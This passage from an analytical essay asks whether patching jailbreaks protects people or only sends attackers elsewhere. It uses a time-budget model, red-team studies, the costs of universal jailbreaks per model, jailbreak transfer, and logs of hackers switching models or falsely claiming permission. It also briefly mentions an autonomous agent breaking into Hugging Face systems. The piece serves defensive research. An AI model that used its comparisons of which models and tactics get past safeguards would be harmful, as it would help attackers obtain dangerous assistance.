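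Keeping pace may still be enough if the developer finds each attack before outsiders do. OpenAI has advantages, including access to the agent's full reasoning, enormous computing power and unlimited private practice, but it also has to find the same weaknesses that outsiders would. In the recreated competition, GPT-Red failed in 16% of scenarios and people succeeded in 13%, so in principle GPT-Red could have missed every scenario that people broke. It probably broke many of the same ones, but OpenAI doesn't report the overlap.

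## Where attackers go after a patch

When Google or OpenAI tests a patched model, the test ends once the attack fails. A real attacker can try something else, so how much harm a patch prevents depends on how easy the alternatives are.

### Attackers with limited time

Suppose that 1,000 people want forbidden help from a model, and that the time they are willing to spend is spread evenly from 0 to 10 hours. Each succeeds if they have enough time for the quickest attack that works. If that attack takes *c* hours, the number who succeed is

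1,000 × (1 − *c*/10)

A one-hour attack lets 900 people succeed. If a patch blocks it but misses a variant that takes 1.2 hours, 880 still succeed. If the patch closes the whole attack family and the next method takes six hours, 400 succeed.

The developer doesn't fully control *c*, because attackers can go elsewhere. Suppose the patch closes the family, but another company's model gives the same help after 1.5 hours of work, including switching time. Then 850 people succeed, only 50 fewer than before the patch. Since everyone would take the quicker route, the developer would see misuse of its own model disappear and could easily conclude that the patch had solved the problem. But if the other model's help is only half as useful, the patch still cuts total harm by more than half.

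| Situation | Hours needed | Attackers who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 1 | 900 |
| The patch misses a variant | 1.2 | 880 |
| The patch closes the family | 6 | 400 |
| The patch closes the family, but another model is easier | 1.5 | 850 |
| Somebody publishes a working method | 0.25 | 975 |

The last row assumes that attackers can share prompts. If copying a published prompt takes 15 minutes, 975 people succeed, however long the method took to find. Even if each of the 400 people who can find the six-hour attack has only a 1% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is about 98%. The benefit of closing the family then lasts only until publication. But sharing also makes narrow patches useful, because blocking the published prompt forces people to spend 1.2 hours on a variant, which reduces the number who succeed from 975 to 880.

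The result also depends on how much time attackers have. If 900 of them instead have at most two hours and the other 100 have between two and ten, missing the 1.2-hour variant matters less, because the patch still stops 90 of the 550 people who would have succeeded. A patch that blocks the whole family leaves only 50 who can still succeed. Those 50 may be the most dangerous, since someone prepared to work for six hours is probably more serious about using the answer.

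The model also assumes that all attackers are equally skilled, know the quickest method and do the same amount of harm. It treats one success as enough, which is wrong for spammers, who need many. The six-hour figure is plausible, since the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed several hours to break recent safeguards.

### Another way into the same system

Attackers usually find it easiest to change their method, because they can keep using the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that attackers routinely devise new attacks that work on new models despite adversarial training.

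New attacks are often old ideas in new wording. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built a set of 67 jailbreak components for FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards. They took most of the ideas from papers, code repositories and online forums, but usually rewrote them because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts that were widely shared. The rewritten versions still worked on some leading models.

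An attacker can also replace a single prompt with a conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the technology company Cisco, compared the two approaches on 15 closed models. Single prompts succeeded 2.7% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while attacks that adapted over several turns succeeded 24.7% of the time. On Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 18% and 73%. But on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, single prompts succeeded 34% of the time and the longer attacks only 8%.

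A patch may even make neighbouring attacks slightly more effective, as Kim and colleagues reported for unfinished prompts. FAR.AI tested two versions of xAI's Grok. Ten of the attacks chosen by an expert worked reliably for biology on Grok 4.3, and none did on Grok 4.5. In chemistry, explosives, cybersecurity and the combined field of radiological and nuclear weapons, the newer version was about as weak as the older one or weaker. These results don't show that a biology patch caused this pattern, since the two versions differ in many ways. Someone who wants help with a pathogen also gains little from a model that will help with malware.

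Attackers can target the application instead of the model. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that in November 2026 researchers bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the damage from prompt injection, by exploiting a weakness in the surrounding software. OpenAI then patched the weakness.

### Another model

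An especially easy option for attackers is to reuse an old jailbreak. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested this on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose weights anyone can download (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every direct harmful request, but a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request. Across three attacks, success rates ranged from 98% to 100% in every field tested, including weapons and cyberattacks. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

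The three attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. Struppek and colleagues describe them as within reach of low-skill attackers, but the researchers carried them out themselves, and a novice might take longer. In the budget model, 975 of 1,000 people succeed with the 15-minute attack. If that attack were blocked, 925 would still succeed with the 45-minute attack, and if both were blocked, 750 would succeed with the 150-minute attack. Leaving a known jailbreak unpatched therefore let people with almost no time or skill succeed, but patching that jailbreak alone would have stopped few people with more time or skill.

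DeepSeek can still add filters to its own online service, which is the version FAR.AI tested, but it can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone with such a copy can keep using the same jailbreak indefinitely, even if every later model resists it.

Closed models also differ greatly in how hard they are to break. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues combined their components at random into 1,000 attacks and tried them on the flagship models of four companies. An expert also put together 500 attacks by hand. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field. The table shows the cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search.

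| Model | Random attacks that were universal | Expert's attacks that were universal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,000 |

An attacker whom Claude or GPT refuses could switch to another model and break it for less than the price of a new phone. It is also unrealistic to assume the same cost for every attacker, as the gap between the random and expert columns shows. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's.

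The last two costs are statistical estimates of the least an attacker would have to spend using this method. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its release, so other methods can succeed where this one failed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the project, notes that the costs assume the attacker already has the tools.

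Conley and Chang found a similar pattern. In their comparison, attacks over several turns succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, depending on the model. The highest rate was for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on cut the rate to 43.5%, so an attacker might not have to change provider to find an easier target. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that companies add to finished products, so those products may be harder to break.

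In July, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) covered the same research. It reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline also gives a success rate of 88%. That matches the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast across many kinds of harmful request, so it should not be read as the success rate for biological weapons.

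These comparisons show that attackers can switch to less protected models, but they don't measure how many do. Those models may also be less capable, which would limit what attackers gain by switching.

### Which jailbreaks transfer

An attacker who switches models saves time if the old jailbreak transfers. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for conditions that make transfer likely. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models, collecting ten answers to each prompt from each model. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. The average of the ten scores was the jailbreak's strength on that model, and the jailbreak counted as a success if any answer scored at least 0.5.

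They also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary language. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly, then calculated

similarity = (neighbouring pairs found in both models) ÷ (neighbouring pairs found in either)

A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good guide to whether it would work on another when the two models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were less similar. Similarity seems to be part of the reason jailbreaks transfer. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts made the two more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred better between them.

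This may be why the old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, since successive models from one company are likely to be similar, though nobody measured how similar these are. It also means that patching one model leaves similar models exposed to the same attack, so a developer who learns of a strong jailbreak could protect more people by warning the developers of those models.

Attacks seem to transfer more easily to weakly protected models. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, built attacks on one model and tried them on others. Several kinds of attack were more successful on average on the new models than on the original. The review warns that attackers with access to advanced models therefore put less protected ones at greater risk. In the other direction, Hofer and colleagues found that prompt injections developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

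Defenders may be able to use transfer too. Many jailbreaks written for large models also work on small ones, and *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether small models can therefore help protect a large one. Such a check would be least useful against attacks that work only on the large model.

### What attackers and defenders have done

Records of real attackers show that some switched to another model, but many didn't need to. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected logs of prompts that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Its *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes one hacker who switched from a model with safeguards to an uncensored version, which did the task without objection. Most of the others persuaded the model they were already using simply by falsely claiming to have permission.

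Another hacker, who was building a tool for flooding websites with traffic, kept arguing with a model after it began to refuse instead of looking for another one. By then the model had already written the basic tool, so its refusals came too late to prevent much of the harm.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers used mostly closed models. That suggests attackers haven't moved to open models in large numbers, but the sample probably overstates how many still use closed ones. Talos found the logs on computers running tools such as Claude Code and Gemini, which connect to closed models. An attacker who had already switched to a private copy of an open model would be less likely to appear in the sample.

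Safeguards also push defenders to other models. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its systems. Its security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the agent's actions. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model that it ran itself. Hugging Face recommended that companies keep their safeguards but that security teams have such a model ready. A patch that pushes both attackers and defenders to the same open model delays the defenders but does little to stop the attackers.

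### Can a patch help attackers?

Software companies have to consider whether a patch will show attackers where the flaw was. An attacker can compare a program before and after an update, see what changed and work out how to exploit computers that still run the old version.

Researchers have automated parts of this work. The survey *The Coming Era of AlphaHacking?* (2018) describes an early system that turned patches into exploits for five real vulnerabilities. Most of these exploits could only crash the program, but the survey notes that early access to a patch can still give an attacker an advantage. *PoCEvolve* (2026) uses language models to write exploits from the code changes that fix a vulnerability. It finds that attackers and defenders often have the patch but no detailed report of the flaw.

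A safety patch for a closed model reveals less to attackers. Outsiders can't compare the old and new weights, and the developer can update every user at once. But outsiders can still compare the model's answers before and after the update. The prompts it newly refuses roughly show what the patch covers, and those it still answers show where the coverage ends. Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters relied on similar feedback. Attackers can probe a model this way whether or not the developer has just patched it, though, so the patch may add little beyond a hint about where to start.

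Someone who wants to jailbreak an open model can avoid a patch by keeping the old version they downloaded. With ordinary software, the person running the old version is usually the victim, so they have good reason to update. Prompt injection is closer to ordinary software, because the victim is the person or company running the agent. If they are slow to update, an attacker who studies the patch may learn how to attack them.

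Published details of a jailbreak may help attackers more than the patch does. FAR.AI's researchers used public descriptions as a source of ideas even when they expected the exact prompts to fail. This is a reason to withhold the details until similar models have patches too, but a much weaker reason to leave a known jailbreak unpatched, because anyone who has already found it can keep using it.

### What crime prevention suggests

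Critics of crime prevention have long argued that if you make one crime harder, criminals will commit another, an effect called displacement. In 2009 Guerette and Bowers published a review of 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier. They looked for displacement and its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls among targets the project didn't protect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives their results by type.

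| What could change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement was therefore far from inevitable, and diffusion was about as common. The percentages measure how often evaluators found any displacement, not how much crime moved. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime moved to other places, on average, than the projects prevented.

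The rows for targets and tactics are the closest parallels to switching models and switching jailbreaks. In both, displacement was more common than diffusion, although the row for tactics is based on only 49 observations. The true displacement rates may be higher, because evaluators can miss crimes that move to other districts or that victims rarely report. Misuse of a model on someone's own computer is even harder to observe.

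Diffusion depends partly on criminals not knowing what has changed. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute it to offenders' uncertainty about how far the extra risk extends and their exaggerated sense that the crime is no longer worth the effort. On the Kirkholt housing estate in England, for example, burglaries fell across the whole estate after only some of the houses received extra protection. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, offenders may believe such measures cover more places than they do.

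An attacker can test whether a jailbreak still works in seconds, often risking nothing worse than a refusal, whereas a burglar has to risk being caught to find out which houses have new locks. Switching to another model is also much easier than travelling to another town. Both differences should make displacement more common and diffusion rarer than in Guerette and Bowers' review. Developers could leave attackers less certain about which jailbreaks still work by suspending accounts after repeated attempts, though this wouldn't deter people who run open models themselves.

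The findings about motivation probably apply better to language models. The Center reports that opportunists tend to stop when a crime becomes harder, while career criminals and people who want money are more likely to look for an alternative. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one improved its security. Likewise, a curious user who copies a jailbreak from the internet may lose interest when it fails, even if another model would have answered.

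Police face a similar problem with "booters", websites that flood other sites with traffic for a fee. They have seized many of these sites' web addresses, but some of the services have come back. In *Taking Down Booters*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, researchers who studied the seizures doubt that police can eliminate the trade, but argue that turning booters from casual tools for teenagers and gamers into niche services for committed criminals would still be a win. In the budget model, this means stopping the people with the least time. That would prevent much of the harm from a nuisance that many people cause, but it would be far less reassuring for help with a biological weapon, because a single committed attacker could do most of the damage.
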